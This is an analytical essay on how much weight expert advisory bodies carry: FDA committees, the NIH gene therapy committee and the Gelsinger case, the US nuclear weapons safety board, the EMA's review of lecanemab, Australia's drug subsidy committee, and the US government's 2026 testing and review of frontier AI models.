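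In March 2026, Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* reported a harsher assessment from a senior official. He said that the meetings were slow and costly, that companies arranged for sympathetic speakers to appear, and that some members had conflicts of interest or had not done the reading. Zhang and colleagues found no link between these conflicts, public speakers' statements or media coverage and disagreement between the agency and its committees. This offers only limited reassurance, because a moving speech could sway both the committee and the agency and leave them in agreement.

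The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills argued that the FDA's published rejection letters cannot replace advisory committees, because the letters contain the agency's own thinking rather than the outside views that committees provide. The letters also cover only drugs that the agency turns down, so the public would have learned nothing from them about aducanumab, whose approval was disputed.

The policy changed again when the FDA's leadership changed. The cancer committee met on 30 April 2026, and the commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, said he wanted more meetings, and by July at least three were scheduled. Peter Pitts, who once oversaw the committees at the FDA, welcomed the return of meetings but worried about who would serve. Shortly before its July meetings, the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, and the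 agency had until two days before the meetings to name the others, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. In September the FDA (2026) began a national search for members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work.

Diamantas then resigned too, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner was next in line as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Congress had not ordered the pause in meetings or their restart. By law, Brenner can continue them or let them lapse again, as long as the FDA gives its reasons whenever it approves a new drug without a meeting.

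## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee: a body that lost its approval power

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) once had a stronger position than the FDA's advisory committees, which the agency has always been free to overrule. For several years, most American researchers could not put new genes into a patient without the RAC's review and the approval of the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. NIH ended the approval requirement in 1997 but kept the committee as a public forum, and in 2019 it stopped the reviews too. We can therefore compare the committee's work with and without a share in approval, although a death in one trial makes the comparison harder to interpret.

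### How a funding agency came to control experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the results might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments and asked NIH to set up a committee to recommend safety rules. The government chartered this committee that year, and it first met in 1975, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). NIH issued the rules, the NIH Guidelines, in June 1976.

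NIH had no statutory power to regulate research, so it made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997), an institution that took any NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, including work that a company funded. A company that took no NIH money and worked alone could ignore them, though NIH noted that many followed them voluntarily.

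Researchers who broke the conditions of their NIH grants could lose their funding. In 1980 an American researcher carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel. He was later censured for misleading regulators and lost access to NIH money, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014). Few university scientists could run a laboratory without NIH money, so for them a grant condition was nearly as binding as a law.

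By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the committee was running short of things to do. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how a presidential commission suggested in a report that year that the committee start reviewing plans to transfer DNA into people. Researchers hoped to treat inherited diseases by giving patients a working copy of a faulty gene, often inside a modified virus called a vector.

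Formally, the committee only made recommendations, and the NIH director decided. In 1988 the committee split over the first proposal to put a foreign gene into patients. One of the researchers behind the proposal recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the director, James Wyngaarden, would not act without a unanimous vote. The committee saw more data and voted 13 to 0 in favour, with one abstention. After NIH settled a lawsuit over the review, the researchers treated their first patient in May 1989. They also needed permission from the FDA, which had its own statutory power over experimental treatments.

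### Two reviews of the same experiment

BioCentury's *Pending RAC changes* (1994) reported that in July 1994 a national task force on AIDS drugs recommended that NIH and the FDA merge their reviews to remove overlap. The following year NIH agreed to send a protocol, the written plan for a trial, straight to the FDA unless it was novel. Only six of the next 36 protocols needed the committee's review, and five of those had entered the system before the change. NIH cancelled two of the committee's meetings in 1996 because there was nothing novel to discuss.

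In July 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the committee. He argued that only NIH had the expertise to review gene therapy in 1990, but that the FDA had since built up a division for it and already held the legal authority. The committee had approved 113 protocols by 1995, and the early fears about safety had not come true. Varmus also worried that outsiders took the committee's approval to mean that a trial's science was good, when the committee mainly judged whether the trial was safe. Some of the approved trials had poor designs. If NIH no longer approved trials, its advisers could criticise their science more freely.

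The complaint of duplication was weaker by then than in 1994, because the 1995 reform had removed most of the double review. But the reform had also left the committee with little to do, which made its cost hard to justify.

NIH received 71 comments, which it analysed in a second *Recombinant DNA Research* notice (1996). Of the 61 that addressed abolition, 41 opposed it. On ending the committee's approval power, 23 comments were in favour and 24 against. All eleven industry comments on that question were in favour, and all six from patient and consumer groups were against. Some commenters warned that the FDA could ignore a committee with no approval power, and others that the FDA did not routinely consider ethics. Varmus then kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and took away its role in approval. According to BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise*, he kept it after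 pressure from Congress and bioethics advocates.

The members endorsed this plan in December 1996 by 12 votes to 0 with two abstentions, despite concerns that the committee would be useless without approval authority, as BioWorld reported. At the same meeting they rejected, by 7 votes to 3, a motion to ask the FDA to report back on what had become of their advice. They voted 12 to 1 to require researchers to report how they had responded to the advice and what changes the FDA had demanded. NIH adopted the new arrangements in October 1997. The FDA therefore had no duty to answer the committee, which depended on researchers to tell it when the FDA had altered a trial.

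### What the committee asked of the Pennsylvania trial

One research group had already failed to do so. Mark Batshaw and James Wilson, of the University of Pennsylvania, were studying ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, in which an inherited shortage of a liver enzyme lets ammonia build up in the blood. Boys with no working enzyme often die as newborns. The researchers planned to give 18 adults with a partial deficiency a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene, mainly to find a safe dose.

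The committee reviewed the plan in December 1995, when it still had a role in approval. NIH's *Minutes of Meeting* (1995) show that the lead reviewer, Robert Erickson, objected to exposing people with almost no symptoms to a potentially toxic treatment. He would have found it more acceptable in children whose lives were at risk. The researchers replied that adults could give informed consent. Erickson also disliked the plan to thread a catheter into the hepatic artery, which supplies the liver, and suggested injecting the treatment into a vein instead. Wilson said tests in primates had shown no difference in toxicity between the two routes, and agreed to use a vein. Another member, Rochelle Hirschhorn, was not sure this was safer.

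The committee approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions, on five conditions. One was that the researchers give the virus through a vein. Stephen Straus, a member from NIH, remained worried about liver damage and found it hard to justify a trial in relatively healthy people.

The FDA then asked for animal tests of the new route. Its officials explained the results four years later, in NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999). When researchers injected the virus into the veins of mice, it reached the ovaries and remained there for 90 days, which meant that patients might pass altered genes to their children. The committee's policy treated such a finding as an "absolute stop", so the FDA put the application on hold. The virus did not reach the gonads of baboons that received it through the hepatic artery, so the FDA and the researchers went back to that route. They also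 switched to a newer version of the virus than the one used in most of the studies the committee's review had relied on.

The FDA had used one of the committee's rules to set aside one of the committee's conditions. The decision was reasonable, and the members might well have agreed with it. But the committee was the obvious body to say whether the rule or the condition mattered more, and neither the FDA nor the researchers asked it.

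Seachrist reported that Batshaw later apologised to the committee and said the change had come while its responsibilities were changing. That excuse is only partly convincing. The trial's first patient received the virus in the spring of 1997, several months before NIH formally gave up approval, so the loss of that power cannot explain the silence, though uncertainty about the committee's future may have contributed. The procedure also had a gap, since the chairman had listed the handling of major protocol changes as an unresolved issue at the 1995 meeting that approved the trial.

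### Who failed Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of the deficiency, which he controlled with diet and drugs. On 13 September 1999 he received the trial's highest dose. He was essentially comatose by the second evening, his lungs and other organs failed, and he died on 17 September. No one had died from this kind of gene transfer before.

Investigators soon found that the researchers had not kept several commitments. The table draws on the 1999 minutes, an FDA letter to one of the researchers, and an account in Distillations magazine.

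| Commitment | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Give the virus through a vein, as the committee required | The FDA and the researchers chose the hepatic artery, and neither told the committee | Both |
| Stop and consult the FDA if any patient had a severe reaction | After a second severe reaction in the fourth dose group, the researchers treated another patient without contacting the FDA | The researchers |
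| Treat a man only as the third patient in each dose group | Gelsinger was the second patient in the sixth group | The researchers |
| Tighten the criteria for taking part | The researchers told the FDA they would do this but did not | The researchers |
| Tell participants about known risks | The researchers did not tell Gelsinger about earlier patients' side effects or the deaths of monkeys at high doses | The researchers |

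The researchers admitted they should have called the FDA about the severe reactions. They maintained that Gelsinger met all the criteria when he enrolled, but his ammonia level had risen by the day of treatment. FDA officials argued that he was too ill by then to take part, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient’s Death*.

Most of these failures concerned promises to the FDA, which had the power to stop the trial. But the FDA received a written summary of the severe reactions about two months after they occurred and let the trial continue. It had also relied on a verbal agreement about when men could take part, even though it asked for that rule because men with the deficiency could be more fragile. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999) reported that Gelsinger's father, Paul, blamed the FDA for not overseeing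 the experiment properly.

The committee's preferred route for delivering the virus would probably not have saved Gelsinger. An FDA toxicologist told the 1999 meeting that the virus damaged animals' livers whichever way it entered the body, and Erickson had said much the same in 1995. The committee's warning about testing the virus on people in fairly good health was more relevant, but the committee itself had overridden that warning when it used its approval power to let the trial proceed.

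Abbey Meyers, a patient advocate who had seconded the motion to approve, still thought that the FDA or the researchers should have come back to the committee. In PBS News Hour's *Questions and Answers with Abbey Meyers* (1999), she also said that committee members had little control over consent forms. When they asked for changes, researchers would say that only their university's review board could make them, and the FDA would say it had no authority to insist. She was describing her years on the committee, so its role in approval had evidently not solved this problem.

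### The reforms of 2000

In January 2000 the FDA halted all human trials at Wilson's institute. In March the FDA and NIH announced that sponsors of gene therapy trials would have to submit monitoring plans, and that the agencies would hold regular public meetings on safety. The FDA had already published a procedure for notifying NIH of protocol changes, which might have alerted the committee to the new route in the Pennsylvania trial.

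Researchers elsewhere had also failed to report serious reactions, including deaths. In late 1999, NIH proposed that researchers disclose deaths and other serious events within 15 days, but a year later the committee was still discussing changes to the reporting rules.

The most important reform for the committee came in October 2000, when NIH barred researchers from enrolling anyone in a trial until the committee had finished its review. Before that, a trial could begin once the FDA and local review boards had cleared it, even if the committee had not yet discussed it. Researchers now had to hear the committee's advice before treating a patient, when changing the trial was still fairly easy. They could still reject the advice, so the reform did not restore the committee's veto.

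The rule strengthened the committee's position without restoring the full double approval of the early 1990s. It also shows that NIH had a third option in 1997 besides approval power and mere comment, which was to make researchers wait for the committee's advice.

### Was the second review worth keeping?

The case for ending the committee's review grew stronger as gene therapy became more familiar. According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the committee received 50 to 100 protocols a year and discussed about 20 per cent of them in public. NIH-funded researchers still had to prepare a thick application for the other 80 per cent. At NIH's request, the Institute of Medicine examined the system and concluded that existing regulation could keep most trials safe and that the committee should review only truly novel ones. In 2016 NIH let universities' review boards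 decide whether to request a review, as *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* explains.

In August 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA, Francis Collins and Scott Gottlieb, wrote that the two agencies were duplicating each other's work and that the FDA could do it alone (Grens, *The NIH Loosens Grip on Gene Therapy Trials*). In April 2019 NIH stopped registering gene transfer protocols, collecting safety reports on them and convening the committee to review them (NIH, 2019). The committee became the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises the NIH director on new biotechnologies in general.

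The Pennsylvania trial offers some support for Collins and Gottlieb. When two bodies review a trial, each can assume that the other has dealt with a problem, and a condition that one imposes can disappear when the other negotiates with the researchers. A single regulator would at least have known all the terms of the trial. But the case could also support keeping both reviewers, since better communication between them would have fixed this.

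Supporters of public deliberation can reply that the two reviews never fully duplicated each other. The FDA examines applications for experimental treatments largely in confidence, partly to protect companies' secrets, whereas the committee met in public and discussed ethics as well as safety. In 1995 Philip Noguchi, an FDA official, told the committee that public discussion of bad reactions in cystic fibrosis trials had helped his agency persuade other researchers to adjust their doses. Otherwise, he said, the FDA would have put trials on hold. He may have been polite because he was addressing the committee, but his example is specific, and the committee did not need approval power to have this kind of influence.

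The committee showed the same strength in December 1999, two years after it lost its approval role. About 450 people attended each of the first two days of its meeting on Gelsinger's death, where the researchers and FDA officials had to explain in public why they had changed the delivery route and how the stopping rule had failed. Press coverage might have revealed much of this anyway, but the members knew enough about the science to press for details, and they collected safety results from other trials with similar viruses.

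The 1997 change thus ended the committee's power to make approval conditional, but the committee could still question researchers in public. It is uncertain how much the lost power mattered. In 1995 a condition got the Pennsylvania researchers to agree to use a vein, which a purely advisory committee might not have achieved. But the condition lasted only until the FDA's tests, because the committee could not check whether the trial still matched what it had approved.

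The change in 2019 ended the RAC's ability to question a trial in public before the first patient received anything. The FDA can still ask its own advisers about a gene therapy in public, but it usually does so when a company wants to sell a product. Earlier review mattered most for treatments like the Pennsylvania virus, which never came close to an application for sale.

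## Advice that must be answered, followed or waited for: three bodies

From 2000, American researchers had to wait for the RAC's advice on a gene therapy trial but did not have to follow it. Legislatures have given advice legal weight in other ways while leaving the final decision to someone else. The US energy secretary must respond in writing to a safety board's recommendations about nuclear weapons plants. The European Commission must wait for a scientific committee's opinion before it authorises a new medicine for the whole EU, and must explain any departure from that opinion. Australia's health minister cannot subsidise a medicine unless an expert committee recommends it.

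| Adviser | What the decision concerns | What the decision-maker must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Safety at plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons | Accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons | The plant keeps running as before |
| European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines | Permission to sell a medicine across the EU | Wait for the opinion and explain any departure | The medicine stays off the market |
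| Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee | Public subsidy for a medicine | Refuse the subsidy unless the committee is in favour | Patients pay the full price or go without |

The defaults differ because a new medicine needs a decision before anyone can sell or subsidise it, while the weapons plants are already running. Delay costs a drug company money, so the company will press for an answer. The US Energy Department loses little by answering its safety board late.

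### The US nuclear weapons safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to advise the energy secretary (Offenhauer, 2009). The secretary both operates and regulates the nuclear weapons plants, according to the board's founding law (reproduced in DNFSB, 2016). The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position in the 1950s, when it promoted the reactors it licensed. But the weapons plants mostly have no outside licensing authority, so the board has no licence to recommend against and can only recommend fixes to the secretary.

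Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the board first sends the secretary a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment. The board then sends the final version, publishes it and invites public comment. The secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation in writing, and the board can allow up to 45 more days. If the secretary rejects the recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.

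A secretary who wants to reject a recommendation from the board has to refuse it publicly twice. A secretary who accepts one must produce a plan within 90 days and normally finish the work within a year of delivering the plan. But the secretary can report to the president and Congress that the work is impracticable for budgetary reasons, or that it would interfere with the required stockpile of weapons. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president decides instead.

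The secretary must therefore give reasons, but this duty is fairly light. The law sets no penalty for a missed deadline and no standard for the quality of the reasons, whereas the Pfizer judgment required EU institutions to answer scientific advice at a comparable scientific level.

### A recommendation that the Department refused twice

The board's dispute with the Energy Department over tritium shows what this procedure can achieve. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive power of nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department, processes it at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

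On 11 June 2019 the board recommended better protection at the plant against an "energetic accident" (DNFSB, *Recommendation 2019–02*, 2019). It feared that many workers could receive radiation doses high enough to make them acutely ill or kill them. It asked the Department to improve the safety of the plant, upgrade its safety programmes and introduce robust controls to prevent such doses.

The timeline in DNFSB's *Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities* (2019) shows that the Department requested 45 extra days. The Department then rejected the whole recommendation on 10 September. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the campaign group SRS Watch, describes this as the first rejection in the board's history. If that is right, secretaries had accepted the board's recommendations, at least on paper, for about thirty years.

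The two sides largely agreed about the hazard but disagreed about whether the Department needed to do more. At a public meeting that October, the Department confirmed that its own calculations gave very high worker doses for some possible accidents, as the DNFSB (2023) later recalled. According to NNSA's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020), the Department held that its existing programmes provided adequate protection, that it had already started or finished the actions the board wanted, and that it planned a new building that could withstand earthquakes. It therefore argued that a formal response to the recommendation would duplicate this work and slow it down.

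The board accepted that this work was aimed at the right problems but doubted that it would fully protect workers in either the near or the long term. It reaffirmed its recommendation without changes on 5 December. On 3 January 2020 Gordon-Hagerty, who ran NNSA, replied, "I do not accept Board Recommendation 2019-2," and called this the secretary's final decision. The Department met the deadlines for both answers. It published the final answer on 11 June 2020, exactly a year after the board issued the recommendation.

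The duty to answer produced public reasons that anyone could compare with the board's. But Gordon-Hagerty signed on the secretary's behalf, so the official who judged the criticism also ran the plant it was about. The second answer reaffirmed the first, and NNSA complained, with some justification, that the board had offered no new substantive information either. By then neither side seemed likely to change its mind, so a second exchange of reasons was probably of little use.

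If NNSA's account was accurate, it was doing much of what the board wanted despite rejecting the recommendation. It might have planned all of this anyway, or done more because the board was watching. The published exchange does not show which, since an agency that rejects advice has good reason to claim it was already dealing with the problem. The board's staff examined the alternative measures and remained critical, according to SRS Watch (2020).

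In October 2023 the DNFSB (2023) wrote to the secretary about tritium again, this time with a more modest request for a yearly report and briefing on safety improvements. NNSA replied for the Department in 2024, noting that the board wanted a prioritized list of improvements with their assigned funding and a schedule. NNSA (2025) replied again the following May. The board therefore got regular information about work that it had been unable to order, but the Department did not send the next report, which was due on 4 April 2026.

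### A board with one member

By then the board was much weaker. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, which it lost when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. Acting chairman Thomas Summers finished his term that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Her term ends in October 2027.

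*DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), from the anti-nuclear site nuclear-news, points out that a single member cannot issue formal recommendations. The secretary still has a duty to answer recommendations, but the board cannot issue new ones. An administration that disliked this duty could therefore avoid it by leaving seats empty, without asking Congress to change the law. That may not have been the intent, since the site blames both Democratic and Republican administrations for the vacancies, which suggests that neglect played a part.

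The board can still do some of its work. Before he left, Summers delegated certain powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the Department. The board's employees, who number about 130 according to SRS Watch, can still inspect plants and write to the Department, provided the Department lets them see what is happening.

The Department has become less willing to give the board information. In July 2025 Summers (2025) told Congress that the Department had not denied the board any information in the previous six months. In January 2026 the DNFSB (2026) reported delays but no formal denials. On 10 March two senior officials issued a memorandum on dealing with the board, and in July the DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials in six months and the worst access problems in its history.

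One of the reviews the board had to abandon concerned electrical testers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Stray current from a faulty tester could be extremely dangerous. The board's staff asked for 33 documents about the testers. NNSA supported two meetings in early 2026, then paused its help on 11 March while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction.

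The Department has given several reasons for holding information back. According to the DNFSB (2026), some career officials said they had not answered certain requests because the board had no quorum. This is a weak reason, as the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. NNSA also withheld some reports and meetings as "pre-decisional", meaning they contained discussion from before a decision. But the law forbids the board to publish such protected material, which would make little sense if Congress had not expected the board to see it.

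The Department has a case on jurisdiction for withholding unrelated material, because the board oversees only defence nuclear facilities and some of NNSA's documents also cover other buildings. But NNSA chooses what to black out, and the board cannot check whether it chose correctly. The law requires that the board have access to whatever it "considers necessary". In December 2019, after the Department had taken a similar position on jurisdiction in an order the year before, Congress also changed the required access from "ready" to "prompt and unfettered".

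The Department has not done much better with advice it accepted. It wrote a plan for carrying out Recommendation 2020-1, on its nuclear safety requirements, but in the first half of 2026 it met none of the commitments that were due or overdue under its plans for open recommendations. In April Lee asked the secretary to explain within 30 days how he would deal with the missing reports and the denials. When he did not reply, she could only tell Congress, which the law required her to do anyway. In late November the board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada, including its schedules of highly hazardous activities, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

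### The European Medicines Agency

Europe divides the work on medicines much as it does on food. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates a medicine through its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, which gives a scientific opinion. The Commission then decides whether to authorise it. An authorisation is valid in every EU country and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as Alzheimer Europe's *European Commission asks the EMA to consider new safety information on lecanemab* (2025) explains.

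The Commission may disagree with the committee, but under Regulation 726/2004, the EU law on these authorisations, it must then attach a detailed explanation to its draft decision. A committee of national representatives votes on the draft and can approve it by a qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of the countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. If there is no such majority for or against, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee. If that committee is also deadlocked, the Commission may adopt the decision. National governments can therefore delay an authorisation quite easily, but they need broad agreement to stop one.

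The Commission seems to depart from the committee's opinions only rarely, though the evidence for this is mostly impressionistic. Describing one delay, Moran (2025) wrote in *Leqembi review stalls again at European regulator* that the Commission "did not as usual nod through" the agency's recommendation. This remark reflects a trade reporter's sense of what is normal and does not include a rate. The Commission does not redo the scientific assessment, so it would find a refusal hard to defend.

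In 2012 the Commission refused to authorise Orphacol, a treatment for two rare inherited liver disorders, although the committee had favoured it. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in July 2013, and the Commission authorised the medicine that September. A study comparing opinions with final outcomes could easily count this case as agreement, even though the Commission had resisted for more than two years.

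### Lecanemab

The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, shows how the Commission can act on doubts without openly departing from an opinion. Like aducanumab, lecanemab clears amyloid from the brain and can cause swelling and bleeding there. In July 2024 the committee advised against it. The applicant asked for a re-examination, and on 14 November a majority of the committee recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients. According to EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer's disease*, the benefits outweighed the risks in people with no more than one copy of the gene variant ApoE4. Patients with two copies face a higher risk of bleeding and swelling.

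The Commission normally decides within 67 days of the opinion, which in this case meant by about 20 January 2025. That date passed, and no authorisation took effect by default. On 31 January the companies announced that the Commission had sent two questions back to the committee. According to a later update to EMA (2024), the Commission asked whether safety information that had appeared since November should change the opinion, and whether the measures for reducing risk were clear enough for doctors to apply correctly.

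The committee concluded in February that its opinion did not need updating. According to Alzheimer Europe (2025), it reached this view by consensus, after being divided in November. Alzheimer Europe also wrote to the EU's health commissioner about its "grave concerns" over the delay. On 21 March the national representatives failed to reach a qualified majority, so the Commission referred its draft to the appeal committee, which was to meet on 7 April. The Commission authorised the drug on 15 April. European Pharmaceutical Review's *European Commission Alzheimer’s drug approval marks advancement for EU patients* describes the patients covered by the authorisation, who are the group the committee had chosen.

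The decision took five months instead of about two, and the Commission followed the advice in the end. Some of the delay was probably justified, because doctors in other countries were already using the drug and new safety data could have affected the decision. But lecanemab treats early Alzheimer's disease, and some patients may have become too ill for it while they waited. Alzheimer Europe represents those patients, so it had reason to give the delay more weight than the Commission did.

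The committee's opinion probably had a good deal of influence on the decision. The governments could not agree even when the committee was in favour, so the Commission would have had great difficulty authorising the drug against the committee's advice. The committee also changed its mind, between July and November, before the Commission took any decision. The same restriction on patients might have persuaded the Commission without the committee's opinion, but there is little sign that anyone at the Commission was working on such a restriction.

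The Commission must formally explain any departure from the committee's advice, but the committee did most of the explaining. When the Commission has doubts, it usually starts by asking a question, which needs much less justification than a refusal and still gives it more time. If the answers don't satisfy it, it can refuse the authorisation, but it must then give its reasons and may have to defend them in court, as it did over Orphacol.

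### Australia's veto over subsidies

Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) has a stronger legal position than the European committee, but on a narrower question. The Therapeutic Goods Administration decides whether a company may sell a medicine, while the PBAC advises the government on whether to subsidise it through the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, which pays much of the cost of listed medicines. No new medicine can be listed unless the committee recommends it, according to the scheme's *Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) Membership*. Doctors may still prescribe an unlisted medicine, but many patients cannot afford an expensive one, so a refusal can be nearly as bad for the maker as a ban.

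The committee considers whether a medicine is good value as well as whether it is safe and works, so it addresses questions that the EU's food law leaves to politicians. Pfizer challenged the committee on this point after the committee declined to recommend Viagra. One issue in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pfizer Pty Ltd v Birkett* (2000) was whether the committee could consider the total cost to the government or only medical factors. The court's appeal decision, *Pfizer Pty Ltd v Birkett* (2001), explained that judges decide whether the committee acted according to law, not whether Viagra should be on the list. Even a successful challenge would therefore normally send a medicine back to the committee.

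Pfizer sued over the committee's advice because that advice was enough to block the listing. An adviser with a veto therefore has to do most of the explaining, whereas the US energy secretary has to explain why he rejects his board's advice. The veto can even benefit a minister, because patients who want a costly drug may blame the committee, and the minister can truthfully say that the law leaves no choice.

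The minister can also refuse a medicine that the committee recommends. In February 2011 the Australian government postponed the listing of several recommended medicines for budget reasons. The government saves money every month that it does nothing, and patients and companies have to put enough pressure on it to change its mind.

A determined government can pay for a medicine against the committee's advice, though this takes more effort. In late 2001, after the committee had declined to recommend the breast cancer drug Herceptin for advanced disease, the government set up a separate programme to pay for it. It could do so because the committee's veto covered only the list, not the whole health budget. Separate programmes are too conspicuous and expensive for a government to use often, so the committee's refusal still settled most cases.

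### Pressure on appointments

Companies that cannot persuade a minister to overrule a committee may try to change who sits on it. Australia had a dispute of this kind in 2000 and 2001. The government proposed term limits for members and a rule that would have automatically disqualified some of the most experienced. It dropped both in a compromise with two other parties in the Senate on 7 December 2000. Kerryn Phelps, president of the Australian Medical Association, welcomed this in the association's *Compromise Must Not Weaken Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee*, but the association warned that everything now depended on whom the government appointed.

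The new law dissolved the committee and two of its subcommittees on 31 December. In *Changes to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee*, Henry and Birkett (2001) thought the haste strange for legislation that looked routine. Donald Birkett, who was named in the title of the Viagra case, had chaired the committee, and David Henry had chaired its economics subcommittee. The Senate had removed a rule that would have automatically disqualified some experienced members, but the government could now leave such members out by not reappointing them.

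Early in 2001 the government appointed Pat Clear, who had led the drug manufacturers' association for five years, to the committee. The World Socialist Web Site's *Corporate appointee undermines Australian drug advisory committee* (2001) reported that he would head it, but the chair went to Lloyd Sansom, a professor of pharmacy. According to The Guardian, a left-wing Australian weekly unrelated to the British newspaper, a government report had warned the year before against giving the industry seats on the committee, because of possible conflicts of interest. Henry told the World Socialist Web Site (2001) that the government was responding to persistent complaints from drug companies.

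This sequence fits the idea that a veto shifts pressure from decisions to appointments. The companies had a clear motive, since they needed one committee's approval to get a large public subsidy, and the government could not legally list a medicine without it. But Henry had just lost his position, and both outlets opposed the government for broader reasons. Governments also replace committee members for ordinary reasons. Clear had only one vote among many, and someone who knows how companies set prices could be useful to a committee that judges value for money.

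Pfizer went to court over Viagra before the government changed the committee's members, and Herceptin's supporters later got their way without new members, so the pressure had not simply moved to appointments. To show that the appointments mattered, researchers would have to find that the new committee recommended medicines that the old one would have refused. A rise in favourable recommendations would be weak evidence, because companies might also have lowered their prices or submitted better trials.

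The American safety board is another reason to doubt that vetoes are the main cause of trouble over appointments. It has never had a veto, and a secretary can lawfully reject everything it recommends. Yet it lost four of its five members without replacements, while the Australian committee at least had all its seats refilled. The difference may come from what happens when a body cannot meet. Without the PBAC, no new medicine could be listed, and patients and drug companies would soon complain. The weapons plants can keep operating without the board, so a president is under much less pressure to fill its seats.

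## US government review of frontier AI models in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body for frontier AI models, tests models before their developers release them, but the law has never required anyone to respond to its findings or act on them. By contrast, the energy secretary must still respond to any formal recommendation from the US weapons safety board, even though the board has lost most of its members. When the Trump administration intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on either decision.

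### A testing body without a statute

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that CAISI describes its focus as "demonstrable risks". It studies, for example, whether hostile actors could use a model to help develop chemical or biological weapons. It also tests foreign models. No statute assigns it these tasks, so an administration can change them without asking Congress.

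CAISI gets American models to test through voluntary agreements. The early ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on the subject.

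A developer can ignore CAISI's findings or decline to hand over a model. Many developers still want the tests, which can uncover a flaw before hackers do. In June OpenAI called on the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. That suggests the company valued CAISI's work, though it might also have preferred a civilian tester with no power over it rather than a security agency that could slow its releases.

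Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The equivalent British body has almost six times as much. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but notes that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to them.

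### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Officials argued over the following weeks about how to respond, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a review of the most capable models.

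Under the order, the government develops classified benchmarks that measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and sets a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. They might be companies that run critical infrastructure and could use early access to repair their systems.

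The order does not mention CAISI. The departments that design the review must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, but the list of officials the NSA director consults about a particular model includes nobody from Commerce. According to Hindustan Times, some administration officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The overlap is only partial, because the order covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

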